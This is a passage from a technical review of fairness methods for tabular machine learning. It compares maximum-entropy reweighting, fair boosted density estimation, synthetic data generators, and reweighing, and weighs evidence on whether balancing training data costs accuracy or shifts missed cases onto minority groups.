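The theorem is also of limited use for planning, because an analyst has to compute p* before calculating δ, and by then can calculate the statistical rate itself.

### What matching averages leaves out

Soen, Husain and Nock (2020), in *Data Preprocessing to Mitigate Bias with Boosted Fair Mollifiers*, object that averages of single attributes don't show how the attributes are related. Two populations can have the same average education and the same average income, even if education predicts income in only one of them. They conclude that the maximum-entropy distribution is as accurate as possible only if the attributes are independent, and point out that there would then be no fairness problem to solve.

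This is too strong as a description of the whole method, because the prior includes the weighted data, which retain most of the relationships between attributes. The uniform part of the prior weakens those relationships. For example, sex and skin tone are perfectly correlated in the table of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men. All the averages are already on target, so p* equals the prior, and at C = 0.5 the correlation is 0.5.

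The objection is much stronger for combinations that the data lack. For these, the prior has only its uniform part, in which all attributes are independent, and multiplying by a separate factor for each attribute leaves them independent. If an analyst uses this method to add dark-skinned women to a dataset that has none, income among the artificial records will be unrelated to education, age or anything else. These records count toward the constraint, but a classifier can't learn from them which dark-skinned women earn over $50,000. Also setting targets for pairs of attributes would capture more of the relationships, but the sum over the uniform part would no longer factor into a simple product, so the method would lose its speed.

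### Boosting from a balanced start

Soen and colleagues propose a different method, fair boosted density estimation. It starts with a distribution that meets the constraint perfectly and moves it toward the data in steps small enough to keep the group shares from moving too far from where they started.

1. Give every group the same share. Within each group, use the group's own records, or a normal distribution fitted to them if the attributes are continuous.
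2. Train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to tell real records from records drawn from the current distribution. Its score c(x) lies between −B and B, and is higher for records that look real.
3. Multiply the probability of each record by exp(ϑ × c(x)), where ϑ is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.

The guarantee comes from asking how much damage one round can do. In the worst case, every record in one group scores B and every record in the other scores −B, so the ratio between the groups changes by a factor of exp(2Bϑ). The analyst can therefore choose the step sizes so that the total change stays within a budget. There are two rules for round t:

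exact rule: ϑ = −ln(tau) / (B × 2^(t+1))

relative rule: ϑ = −ln(tau) / (2 × B × t)

Under the exact rule, the steps halve each time, and the representation rate stays above tau however many rounds there are. Under the relative rule, the steps shrink more slowly, so the distribution can get closer to the data, but the guarantee weakens to tau^(1 + ln T). For tau = 0.9, the lowest possible representation rates are:

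| After round | Exact rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.786 |

The formula for the relative rule gives 0.76 at T = 5, a little below the 0.786 in the table, because it replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, which is 2.28, with the larger number 1 + ln 5, which is 2.61. (Soen and colleagues print 0.78, having rounded the sum to 2.3.)

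Soen and colleagues prove that the divergence between the learned distribution and the data keeps falling if each classifier separates real from generated records by a minimum margin. When the margin is small, the step size must also meet an extra condition. Under the exact rule, the divergence can fall by at most −ln(tau) in total, or about 0.105 at tau = 0.9.

### How much boosting adds to group weights

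In their 2020 experiments, Soen and colleagues constrained only the representation rate. They ran 50 rounds with decision trees on Adult and on the small COMPAS dataset, and the representation rate always ended above 0.92. The relative rule guarantees only about 0.17 at tau = 0.7 after 50 rounds. But in simulated data with two groups in a ratio of nine to one, the rate fell close to tau under the exact rule and below tau under the relative rule.

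Boosting brought the learned distribution only slightly closer to the data. For sex in Adult, at tau = 0.7 and with the exact rule, it reduced the divergence on the training data from 0.061 to 0.054 but raised it on held-out data from 0.087 to 0.089. In COMPAS, boosting also reduced the divergence on held-out data, but only slightly.

Group weighting is simpler and does better on this criterion. When the data are a finite table, the starting distribution is the same as group weights at tau = 1. By the argument in the previous section, which works for the divergence in either direction, the closest distribution with a representation rate of at least 0.7 also comes from group weights, with women at 41.2% of the total. Its divergence from the Adult training data would be about 0.014. Boosting ended further away because it took small steps and finished with a rate of 0.949, well above the required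 minimum. Boosting also doesn't add combinations missing from the data, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

Boosting has uses that this comparison leaves out. It can work with continuous attributes, and its trees can reveal connections the analyst had not considered. When Soen and colleagues balanced COMPAS by sex, the first tree split on race, which suggests that balancing one attribute had disturbed the distribution of the other.

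The 2020 paper also contains a lemma meant to connect balanced data with fair predictions. Under the lemma, if a dataset has representation rate tau and a classifier's false negative rate is at most (tau − ρ)/(1 + tau), then the classifier's true positive rate in one group is at least ρ times its rate in the other. The lemma is false as stated because the proof uses each group's share of all records where it needs the group's share of the positive records. For example, a dataset of 500 women with 100 positives and 500 men with 250 has a tau of 1. A classifier that misses 80 of the positive women and none of the positive men has a false negative rate of 23%, which is within the limit of 25% for ρ = 0.5. But it finds 20% of the positive women and 100% of the positive men, a ratio of only 0.2 even though the groups are the same size.

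### The published version and its experiments

The published version, *Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families* (2023), does not include the lemma. It also controls the statistical rate. The starting distribution still gives every group the same share, but it now raises low base rates to a chosen fraction of the highest one. In the example with groups A and B, a fraction of 1 would raise A's base rate from 20% to 50%, and a fraction of 0.9 would raise it to 45%. The classifiers can now take the label and the group as inputs, too.

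For the exact rule with a fraction of 1, Soen and colleagues state that the statistical rate stays above tau and the representation rate stays above the square root of tau, which is 0.894 when tau is 0.8. But their proof has an inequality the wrong way round. With the step sizes they give, their lemmas guarantee only 0.8 for the representation rate and 0.64 for the statistical rate for that tau. Halving the steps would restore both stated guarantees.

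This probably explains a result that puzzled them. In data on police stops in Minneapolis, with race as the sensitive attribute, the method raised the representation rate from 0.183 to 0.847, short of the 0.894 they expected. They attribute the shortfall to numerical error in the sampling, but 0.847 is above the corrected limit of 0.8. When they started from a fraction of 0.9, the rate was 0.918, which is also below the stated limit (0.943) and above the corrected one (0.889).

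The main experiments compare 32 rounds of boosting at tau = 0.8 with the maximum-entropy method and with TabFairGAN, a neural-network generator by Rajabi and Garibay that targets outcomes rather than group shares. The accuracy figures are for a decision tree trained on the generated records and tested on real ones. The boosting rows use the exact rule and a starting fraction of 1.

| Data | Method | Representation rate | Statistical rate | KL divergence | Accuracy |
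|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Original data | 0.496 | 0.360 | – | 0.803 |
| Adult, sex | Boosting | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.122 | 0.785 |
| Adult, sex | Maximum entropy | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.773 |
| Adult, sex | TabFairGAN | 0.516 | 0.862 | 1.68 | 0.781 |
| COMPAS, race | Original data | 0.662 | 0.747 | – | 0.660 |
| COMPAS, race | Boosting | 0.966 | 0.988 | 0.135 | 0.641 |
| COMPAS, race | Maximum entropy | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.164 | 0.648 |
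| COMPAS, race | TabFairGAN | 0.632 | 0.727 | 2.71 | 0.591 |

Boosting stays somewhat closer to the data than maximum entropy, and maximum entropy gets slightly closer to perfect balance. Neither method is consistently more accurate. The 2020 paper reported a much larger gap in divergence on Adult, with 0.09 for boosting and 0.48 or 0.90 for maximum entropy, depending on the target averages. That comparison was misleading because the maximum-entropy method was also equalizing outcomes, while boosting left the statistical rate at about 0.38. Most of the gap disappeared once both methods had to change the outcomes.

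Both methods changed group shares and outcome rates together, so the accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of the representation-rate constraint. The results for race in Adult suggest that this effect may be small. The original statistical rate for race was 0.601, so there was less of an outcome gap to close. Boosting raised the representation rate from 0.170 to 0.914, a far bigger change in group shares than for sex, and accuracy fell only from 0.803 to 0.800.

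Boosting was also slow, taking about five minutes on the Adult dataset compared with two seconds for maximum entropy. However, Soen and colleagues note that most of the improvement came in the first eight rounds.

Sparse data caused more trouble. A Dutch census dataset in Soen and colleagues' appendix has 60,420 records and almost six million possible combinations of attributes, so at least 99% of the combinations never occur. A distribution built from the training records gives zero probability to combinations that appear only in the test set. Soen and colleagues therefore mixed the starting distribution half and half with a uniform one, much as Celis and colleagues do with their prior. In this version of boosting, combinations missing from the training records all start with the same probability, but later classifiers can adjust those probabilities using several attributes at once.

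### Recent generators

Neural generators that take the sensitive group as an input offer a more direct way to set group shares, because the analyst can request the desired number of records from each group. This enforces any representation rate exactly, but the quality of the records depends on how well the generator has learned each group. *FairTabGen (2025)* reports synthetic hospital records, modelled on the MIMIC-IV dataset, in which the representation of the majority racial group fell by 30.27% and that of the minority group rose by 30.75%, while the balance of the sexes changed by less than 1%.

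Other generators focus on outcomes. The decision-tree generator in *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) resamples records within the leaves of its trees, which is meant to keep sensitive attributes from unfairly influencing predictions. It takes about a second on a medium-sized dataset. *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) balances the combinations of group and label using a diffusion model, which generates a record by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. If all combinations are equally common, the groups are the same size and have the same base rate, but with a yes/no label that rate has to be 50%, about twice the true figure in Adult.

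*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) describes a diffusion model that picks each record's group with a fair coin and then generates the rest of the record for that group. They write that this achieves demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups, "by construction". The coin makes the groups equal in size on average, but a generator that reproduces each group faithfully keeps the gap between their base rates, just as group weights do.

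Their results confirm this. Classifiers trained on the synthetic records had an average statistical rate of 0.702 on real data from three datasets, which is 47% better than with the generator of Yang and colleagues but still short of parity. The classifiers also lost about 15 points of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. Equal group sizes are unlikely to explain such a large loss, because Celis and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy on Adult when they balanced the sexes with group weights.

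## The view that balanced training data costs little accuracy

In several experiments, applying a representation-rate constraint to the training data hardly reduced a model's accuracy, even though the constraint changes the mix of people in the data. There is also a theoretical argument that moderate balancing should lower the average loss, even for a population whose groups are very unequal in size.

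### Changing the group shares and nothing else

Celis and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used a version of Adult with four features (sex, race, age and years of education) and two versions of COMPAS, in which a positive label means a new arrest. The small COMPAS version has five features and the large one has 19 attributes.

They split each dataset into five parts, built a balanced distribution from four of them, and trained a decision tree on 10,000 records drawn from it. They then tested the tree on the fifth part, which still had its original mix of groups. They did this 100 times with each of the five parts as the test part, so every figure is an average over 500 trees. Naive Bayes classifiers gave similar results.

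One of the methods they compared, the group weights of King and Zeng, isolates the effect of a representation-rate constraint:

| Data | Representation rate | Accuracy | Statistical rate of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.49 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| Small COMPAS, sex | 0.24 → 0.98 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Small COMPAS, race | 0.66 → 0.99 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
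| Large COMPAS, sex | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| Large COMPAS, race | 0.06 → 0.98 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.72 → 0.71 |

Accuracy stayed the same in three of the five cases. It fell by a statistically significant two points in both tests on large COMPAS. The figures are given to only two decimals, so losses of less than a point might not show. The classifiers' predictions remained as unequal as before. On Adult, the tree still predicted a high income for women at about a third of the rate for men.

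On Adult, accuracy fell only with methods that equalize outcomes. Reweighing, which leaves the group shares alone, scored 0.78. The maximum-entropy method, which enforces both rates, scored 0.77 or 0.76 depending on its target averages. Celis and colleagues write that the loss was at most 0.03, but the drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is 0.04. Rounding may explain the difference. On large COMPAS, maximum entropy scored 0.63 or 0.64, about the same as group weights alone, so equalizing outcomes as well made almost no further difference to accuracy.

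Adult is an undemanding test, though. About 24% of its records have the positive label, so never predicting a high income would be right about 76% of the time. The tree trained on the original data is only four points more accurate than that rule. Group weights preserved all of that advantage, while maximum entropy with the less favourable targets lost nearly all of it.

### Why some balancing can lower the overall loss

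It may seem that the best training set for a population is a miniature copy of it. Rolf and colleagues argue that this is usually wrong, because a small group's first few hundred records teach a model more than the same number added to a group that already has thousands. They assume that if a training set has n records, n_g of them from group g, the average loss on members of group g is roughly

σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

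The first term shrinks as more records from the group are added. The second shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new records come from. The third, δ_g, is a floor that more data cannot lower. All the constants have to be estimated from data. τ_g is unrelated to the tau of a constraint.

If an analyst trains a separate model for each group, the second term disappears, because other groups' records are of no use. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, the first term disappears. A linear model in which the groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts falls in between. Rolf and colleagues show that its expected squared error for group g is about

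s² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

where s² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of features. Only the group's own records help to estimate its intercept, while everyone's records help to estimate the slopes.

The overall loss is the average of the group losses, weighted by each group's share of the population, γ_g. Suppose a researcher can afford n records and is free to choose the allocation. The second and third terms are the same for every allocation, so only the first matters. At the best allocation, swapping a record from one group for a record from another brings no gain, which means that γ_g × σ_g² / (share of g)^(p+1) is equal across groups. Solving for the shares gives Proposition 2:

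best share of group g = (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

The exponent 1/(p+1) is less than 1, so it brings the shares closer together. By Corollary 1, if σ is the same for all k groups, any group that makes up at most 1/k of the population should make up at least as large a share of the training set as it does of the population.

For example, take a minority that is 10% of the population, with equal σ and p = 1. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority's best share is 0.316/1.265, or 25%. The table gives the first term of the loss in units of σ²/n:

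| Minority share of training set | Representation rate | Minority's term | Majority's term | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 10.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 44.4% | 0.80 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Raising the minority's share from 10% to 25% cuts its term by more than half and raises the majority's by a fifth, so the average falls from 2 to 1.6. Full parity brings the average back to 2. A constraint of 0.8 is still better than matching the population's proportions, but it achieves less than half of the possible reduction.

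With p = 1 and equal σ, proportional and equal shares perform equally well, whatever the sizes of the groups. The best training set has a representation rate equal to the square root of the population's rate, which is 1/3 here because the population's rate is 1/9. A rate of 0.8 would therefore be ideal for a population with a rate of 0.64, in which the smaller of two groups makes up 39%.

Assuming p = 1 favors balancing. If p is 0.5, the minority's best share is only 19%, and equal shares make the first term 12% larger than proportional shares do. Even then, the effect on the total loss may be tiny, because the other two terms don't change.

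The groups may also differ in σ. For two groups, Corollary 2 implies that equal shares can be best only if the smaller group has the larger σ, meaning that its loss depends more heavily on its own records. A 10% minority's σ² would have to be nine times the majority's.

### Weights as a substitute for collection

Proposition 2 is about records not yet collected. Proposition 1 of Rolf and colleagues implies that weighting a fixed dataset is usually second best.

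The proposition concerns how precisely a weighted sample estimates a fixed model's loss. A researcher can make a group count for more by giving its records larger weights or by collecting more of them, so many combinations of weights and allocation give the same expected value. The estimate has the least random error when each record's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss within its group. If that standard deviation is the same in every group, the best weights are equal, and the researcher should reach the target shares entirely by collecting records in those proportions.

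In the earlier table of 1,000 records, with 200 from group A and 800 from group B, weighting the groups to equal shares gave an effective sample size of 640. Collecting 500 records from each group would raise it to 1,000. But the proposition, like the effective sample size, applies to averages and not to the accuracy of a trained model.

### Varying the allocation in five datasets

Rolf and colleagues then varied the allocation while holding the total number of records fixed. They kept the total small enough to fill every allocation with distinct records, so they did not need to duplicate any.

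| Dataset | Prediction | Groups, with the first group's population share | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing in a photo moves by air or land | Animals (10%), vehicles | 10,000 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over (43%), younger patients | 4,092 |
| Goodreads | A reader's rating, from the text of a review | History (38%), fantasy | 50,000 |
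| Mooc | Whether an online student earns a certificate | At most secondary education (16%), more | 3,897 |
| Adult | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women (50%), men | 10,771 |

The researchers chose the population shares for CIFAR-4 and Adult themselves. They used neural networks for the two image datasets, logistic regression for Goodreads and random forests for the other two. For each dataset, they tried up to 25 allocations, ranging from no examples from the first group to only examples from that group, and repeated each ten times.

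In all five datasets, the overall loss was nearly flat across the middle of the range of allocations, although the losses of individual groups could vary considerably. On CIFAR-4, the overall loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training photos. On ISIC, it rose sharply when older patients made up less than 20%. Extreme allocations mattered less in the other three datasets, but the best allocation always included some records from each group.

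With two groups, a constraint of 0.8 keeps each share between 44% and 56%, well inside the range where the accuracy curve is flat. This is the best evidence that balancing training data lowers accuracy very little, because it covers images and text as well as tabular data and doesn't depend on a particular balancing method. But a flat curve also means that moderate imbalance has little effect on accuracy.

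The experiments also tested two ways of compensating for a poor allocation during training, weighting the groups by their population shares and minimizing the loss of whichever group was doing worst. Both helped most when one group was almost absent and made little difference once the allocation was good. Weighting had little effect on Mooc and Adult and increased the loss on Goodreads.

Discarding records from a large group can even improve performance. The ISIC archive combines several studies, and the largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in one experiment. Its images were all benign and easy to recognize by their coloured dots. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, the AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. SONIC is unusual, but this result contradicts the scaling law, under which more data always helps.

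### How far to trust the formula for the best allocation

The scaling law reproduces the general trends in the five datasets, but the data don't determine its constants precisely. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to about 1,240 training runs per dataset. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of σ was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. On Mooc, removing the demographic features changed the estimated exponent for less educated students from 0.14 to 1.0.

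Proposition 2 also requires the same exponent for every group, but the fitted exponents often differed. On Adult they were 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men. An exponent of 0.018 means that doubling the number of women reduces the first term by about 1%. Only the CIFAR-4 exponents were near 0.5. Most of the others were 0.2 or lower, far below the 1 used in the worked example.

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also reports that small changes in the fitting procedure or the choice of data points greatly altered the constants. Some groups, including those defined by gender in the MIMIC medical data, did not improve at all when they made up a larger share of the records, so there was no trend to fit. The figure of 25% for a 10% minority therefore illustrates the direction of the effect and shouldn't serve as a target.

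Rolf and colleagues tested in a simulation with Goodreads reviews whether a rough fit can still help someone plan a dataset. They fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre and computed the allocation that should minimize the loss of the worse-off genre. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews using that allocation, the population's proportions or equal shares. Averaged over ten trials, the fitted allocation gave the lowest loss for the worse-off genre at every size, and its overall loss was no higher than that of the other two.

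The allocations that did this were far from balanced. A search over all allocations in steps of one percentage point found that the best share for history was between 1% and 7%, depending on training set size, although history makes up 38% of the population. The fitted recommendations were also erratic, ranging from almost zero to 82% history across the ten trials for a training set of 40,000, eight times the size of the pilot. On this dataset, equal shares reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but they were not the best way to help the worse-off group.

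### Larger models and newer data

Adult, COMPAS and CIFAR are small, old benchmarks, and a result from a decision tree with four features may not apply to a large neural network. Recent experiments with image, video and language models have mostly produced similar results, but few isolate the effect of each group's share of the training data.

The largest gains from balance are in work on deepfakes by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairTalking-Bench*. They built a collection of real and AI-generated videos of people talking, balanced across 48 combinations of race, gender and age. They then trained four detectors on balanced and imbalanced sets of the same size, 4,743 videos each. Balanced training was more accurate for all four:

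| Detector | Accuracy, imbalanced training | Accuracy, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.06% | 99.35% |
| FTCN | 97.20% | 98.20% |
| TALL | 97.43% | 99.50% |
| Adapter | 96.54% | 99.77% |

The test set was balanced too, which favours balanced training. In a population with groups of very unequal size, the gains might be smaller or disappear. When Wu and colleagues tested the detectors on real and fake videos of the same people, their AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors had probably relied partly on differences between the people in the real videos and those in the fake ones, so some of the gain from balance may have come from using those differences better.

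*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compares models that classify gender from photographs of faces. It reports that a model trained on a balanced dataset, BalancedFace, had slightly lower overall accuracy than models trained on two existing datasets, UTKFace and FairFace. The paper attributes this to the larger groups in the existing datasets, on which a model can specialize. But FairFace was also designed to be balanced by race, gender and age, and the three datasets differ in more than their group shares, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balance from that of the photographs themselves.

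Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested many more allocations in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They fine-tuned a standard image model on three datasets and a language model on a fourth, using 343 mixtures of four groups for each dataset. Each group combines a label with another attribute. In one dataset, the label is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the attribute is whether the background is water or land. They measured success by the average of the four group accuracies.

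The best tenth of the mixtures included many that were far from equal, and some of these scored higher than the equal mixture. Their higher scores are weak evidence against balance, since a few of the 343 mixtures would beat the equal one by luck. The range of mixtures in the best tenth is a version of the flat region that Rolf and colleagues found, this time with larger models and four groups. The evidence is similar for balancing labels instead of groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports nearly identical average accuracy on bird and celebrity photographs whether the training method copied, discarded or weighted records to balance the labels.

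Pan and colleagues also analyse a simplified model with unlimited data, in which the attribute itself has no bearing on the label. When the label and the attribute are equally and moderately hard to detect, equal groups give an accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixtures on their grid reach at least 91.8%. Their equations help to explain why so many mixtures do well. If half the records with each background are waterbirds, the background carries no information about the bird, and the best classifier ignores it. Accuracy is therefore 92.1% whether the backgrounds are split 50/50 or 90/10. It falls if waterbirds are more common against one background than the other, or if the two kinds of bird are unequal in number. In this model, a constraint on the shares of the backgrounds alone would neither reduce nor improve accuracy.

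## The view that balancing has a cost that overall accuracy hides

Most of the evidence that balancing does little harm comes from overall accuracy, which can stay the same while errors move from one group to another. Suppose an analyst tests a classifier on 200 people from group A and 800 from group B. If balancing the training data causes 16 more errors in A and 16 fewer in B, overall accuracy doesn't change, but A's accuracy falls by eight percentage points and B's rises by two.

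A large loss of accuracy for a small group may barely change overall accuracy. When a group makes up 5% of the test records, a fall in its accuracy from 90% to 70% lowers the overall figure by one point. Accuracy also counts a missed case and a false alarm as one error each. A screening model that misses ten more sick people and flags ten fewer healthy ones is as accurate as before, but most patients would consider it worse.

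A smaller gap between groups isn't reassuring either, because the gap can shrink when the better-off group does worse and no group does better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down". *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) rules it out with a no-harm test, which a method passes only if no group has a higher expected loss than under ordinary training.

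### A simulation in which missed cases moved between groups

Ionescu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this view. They tested Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, which gives every group the same base rate, on simulated data, so the labels were correct by design.

Each of the simulation's 3,000 repetitions generated 10,000 records for each of six conditions, and classifiers were trained on 70% of the records and tested on the rest. The conditions varied group A's share of the records (20% or 50%) and its base rate (about 7%, 10% or 13.5%). Group B's base rate was always about 10%. The models received each person's group as an input, along with three features unrelated to group membership.

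When the groups had equal base rates, reweighing did almost nothing. Otherwise, it raised the false negative rate of whichever group had the higher base rate. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Group with the higher base rate | Its base rate | Other group's base rate | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (20%) | 13.5% | 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
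| Half the records (A) | 13.5% | 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half the records (B) | 10% | 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Majority (80%) | 10% | 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but 74% of that narrowing came from worse detection in the minority and the rest from better detection in the majority.

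In a population of 10,000 people with these proportions, the model would miss about 16 more cases among the 2,000 minority members and about 17 fewer among the 8,000 others, so the total number of missed cases would hardly change. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group would not have revealed the harm, which is visible only in each group's false negative rate. The model flagged 154 fewer people per 10,000 minority members. Of these, 82 were real cases that it missed and 72 would have been false alarms, so the minority's errors rose by only about 10 per 10,000, lowering its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

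Ionescu and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other classifiers, and the minority's false negative rate rose in all of them. Across all six classifiers, the rise was between 3.9 and 6.2 points. With the decision tree, the two groups' false negative rates differed by only 0.3 points before reweighing. Reweighing raised the minority's rate by 4.5 points and left the majority's almost unchanged, which widened the gap to 4.3 points.

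### Why the smaller group's predictions move further

The weights cause this effect. If a minority makes up 20% of the data and has a base rate of 13.5%, and the majority has a base rate of 10%, the overall base rate is 10.7%. Reweighing gives positive minority records a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79, and negative minority records a weight of 0.893/0.865, or 1.03. The model therefore learns odds of a positive label for minority members that are 0.77 times the true odds.

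The general rule is simplest in log-odds. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Reweighing shifts every prediction for group g by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g)

where the first term uses the overall base rate and the second uses the group's own. For the minority, the shift is −2.12 − (−1.86), or −0.26. For the majority, it is −2.12 − (−2.20), or about +0.08. The overall base rate is an average weighted by group size, so it lies close to the majority's rate, and the minority has further to move. With groups of equal size the overall rate would be 11.75%, and the shifts would be −0.16 and +0.18.

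A model that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 50% will now flag minority members only if their true risk is above about 57%, and majority members if it is above 48%. This also explains why accuracy barely changed. The minority members who lose their flag have a true risk between 50% and about 57%, so only slightly more than half of them are real cases (82 of 154, or 53%, in the simulation). Removing their flags therefore prevents nearly as many false alarms as it adds misses.

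The formula is exact only when the sample is large and the logistic regression has the right form and no penalty on its coefficients. But the harm from balancing was larger for a minority than for a majority under all six classifiers.

The pattern isn't limited to reweighing. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) studies the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap in positive predictions between groups within a chosen limit. If the classifier can use group membership, it raises the decision threshold for the group with more positive predictions and lowers it for the other. Each threshold moves by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so a 20% minority's threshold moves four times as far as the majority's. A better learning algorithm can't avoid this, because the result already assumes the best possible one.

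The group with more positive predictions is called "advantaged". That makes sense for loans, but in disease screening it may be the sicker group. In that case, a rule that reduces the advantaged group's positive predictions means fewer diagnoses for the group with more disease.

When the classifier can't use group membership, the direction of the effect depends on the data. The classifier must make the same decision for people with the same features, so changing its decision for features typical of one group also changes it for members of the other group who share them. Both groups can therefore gain or lose positive predictions together. The simulated result may not apply to clinical models that leave out race.

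Ionescu and colleagues also point out that reweighing can be the right remedy when labels undercount illness. In their example, if women in a minority have more postpartum depression and doctors record it accurately, reweighing increases missed cases among them. But if doctors screen these women less often, the data will contain too few cases, and raising their predicted risk may partly correct the error. In the simulation where the minority's base rate was 7%, reweighing lowered the minority's false negative rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0 points. The labels there were accurate, so this shows the direction of the correction but not how well it would work on biased records.

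### Whether benchmarks on real data would detect the harm

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a benchmark for methods that alter training data. They trained a logistic regression on Adult with and without reweighing and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive records and its accuracy on negative records. With reweighing, balanced accuracy stayed about the same and most of the gaps between the sexes narrowed. They conclude that fairness improved without a loss in performance.

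But they report balanced accuracy for the whole population and, for the groups, only the gaps between them. The results for the minority in the simulation would pass the same checks, since total missed cases barely changed and the gap narrowed. Neither figure shows whether women gained, men lost, or both.

The benchmark also includes an extreme case, in which a method that learns a new representation of the data gave all 1,000 people in a German credit dataset the positive label. The statistical rate was 1, meaning perfect parity, but the data were useless for training a classifier because every label was the same.

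*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each group after applying eight methods, including reweighing, to 44 prediction tasks built from five tabular datasets. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose by a large amount for the less favoured group in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell by a large amount for the more favoured group in 25% to 63%. The methods that narrowed gaps most also tended to cause larger losses for the favoured group. These real data show the same kind of transfer as the simulation, although here the group that lost was usually the one that started with better outcomes.

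Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best method only to the less favoured group. This kept the method's gains and spared the other group, but raised the overall rate of positive predictions by about one percentage point compared with applying the method to everyone. That is an easy solution if an institution can approve or treat more people, but it doesn't help if the number of places is fixed.

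A study of US census data is more reassuring about reweighing. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, took cases where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex and checked for damage among combinations of the two, such as Black women. Damage meant that the gap between combinations widened by at least one point or that accuracy for the worst-off combination fell by at least half a point. This happened in 36.2% and 29.6% of cases for the two methods that altered only the training data without group-specific mixing, one of which was reweighing. Rerunning ordinary training with a different random seed and sample produced changes that large in 55.0% of cases.

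The comparison is a useful warning against attributing every loss to the method. However, Tomar's test would also miss the harm that Ionescu and colleagues found, because in their results the gap narrowed and the minority's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

### The costs of outcome constraints and of share constraints

The main limit on this evidence is that reweighing doesn't change group shares. The extra missed cases therefore result from equalizing outcomes, which analysts often do while balancing the groups.

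Group weights don't cause this shift if the model's inputs include each person's group, because the weights leave the odds within each group unchanged. If the inputs don't include it, giving one group more weight can change predictions for both groups, so there is still some risk of harm that overall accuracy doesn't show.

The algorithm of Celis and colleagues enforces both constraints by multiplying the two kinds of weight, and it shifts the log-odds exactly as far as reweighing alone does. An analyst who used it only to increase the representation of women in the data would also change what the model predicts for them.

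Balancing the groups first can protect a minority from part of this effect. If the analyst gives the two simulated groups equal weight and then equalizes their base rates at the new average of 11.75%, the minority's shift is −0.16 instead of −0.26, while the majority's grows from +0.08 to +0.18.

An outcome constraint reduces accuracy for the group with the higher base rate, regardless of group size. A share constraint can also reduce accuracy, but the group it affects depends on size instead of base rate. When the size of the training set is fixed, a share constraint leaves the larger group with fewer records, which raises that group's loss under the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues.

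Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, provide the best comparison of the two kinds of weighting on real data. Among the methods they tested were group weights that make the groups equal and group-and-label weights that make every combination of group and label equally common. The table shows the accuracy of a neural network, with the difference in error rate between the two groups in brackets, both in percentage points:

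| Dataset, sensitive attribute | No weights | Group weights | Group-and-label weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 96.9 (0.4) | 96.1 (1.8) | 92.7 (6.6) |
| German credit, age | 76.0 (13.6) | 80.2 (20.1) | 76.0 (16.5) |
| LSAC (law students), sex | 90.6 (2.3) | 90.6 (2.1) | 77.1 (0.7) |
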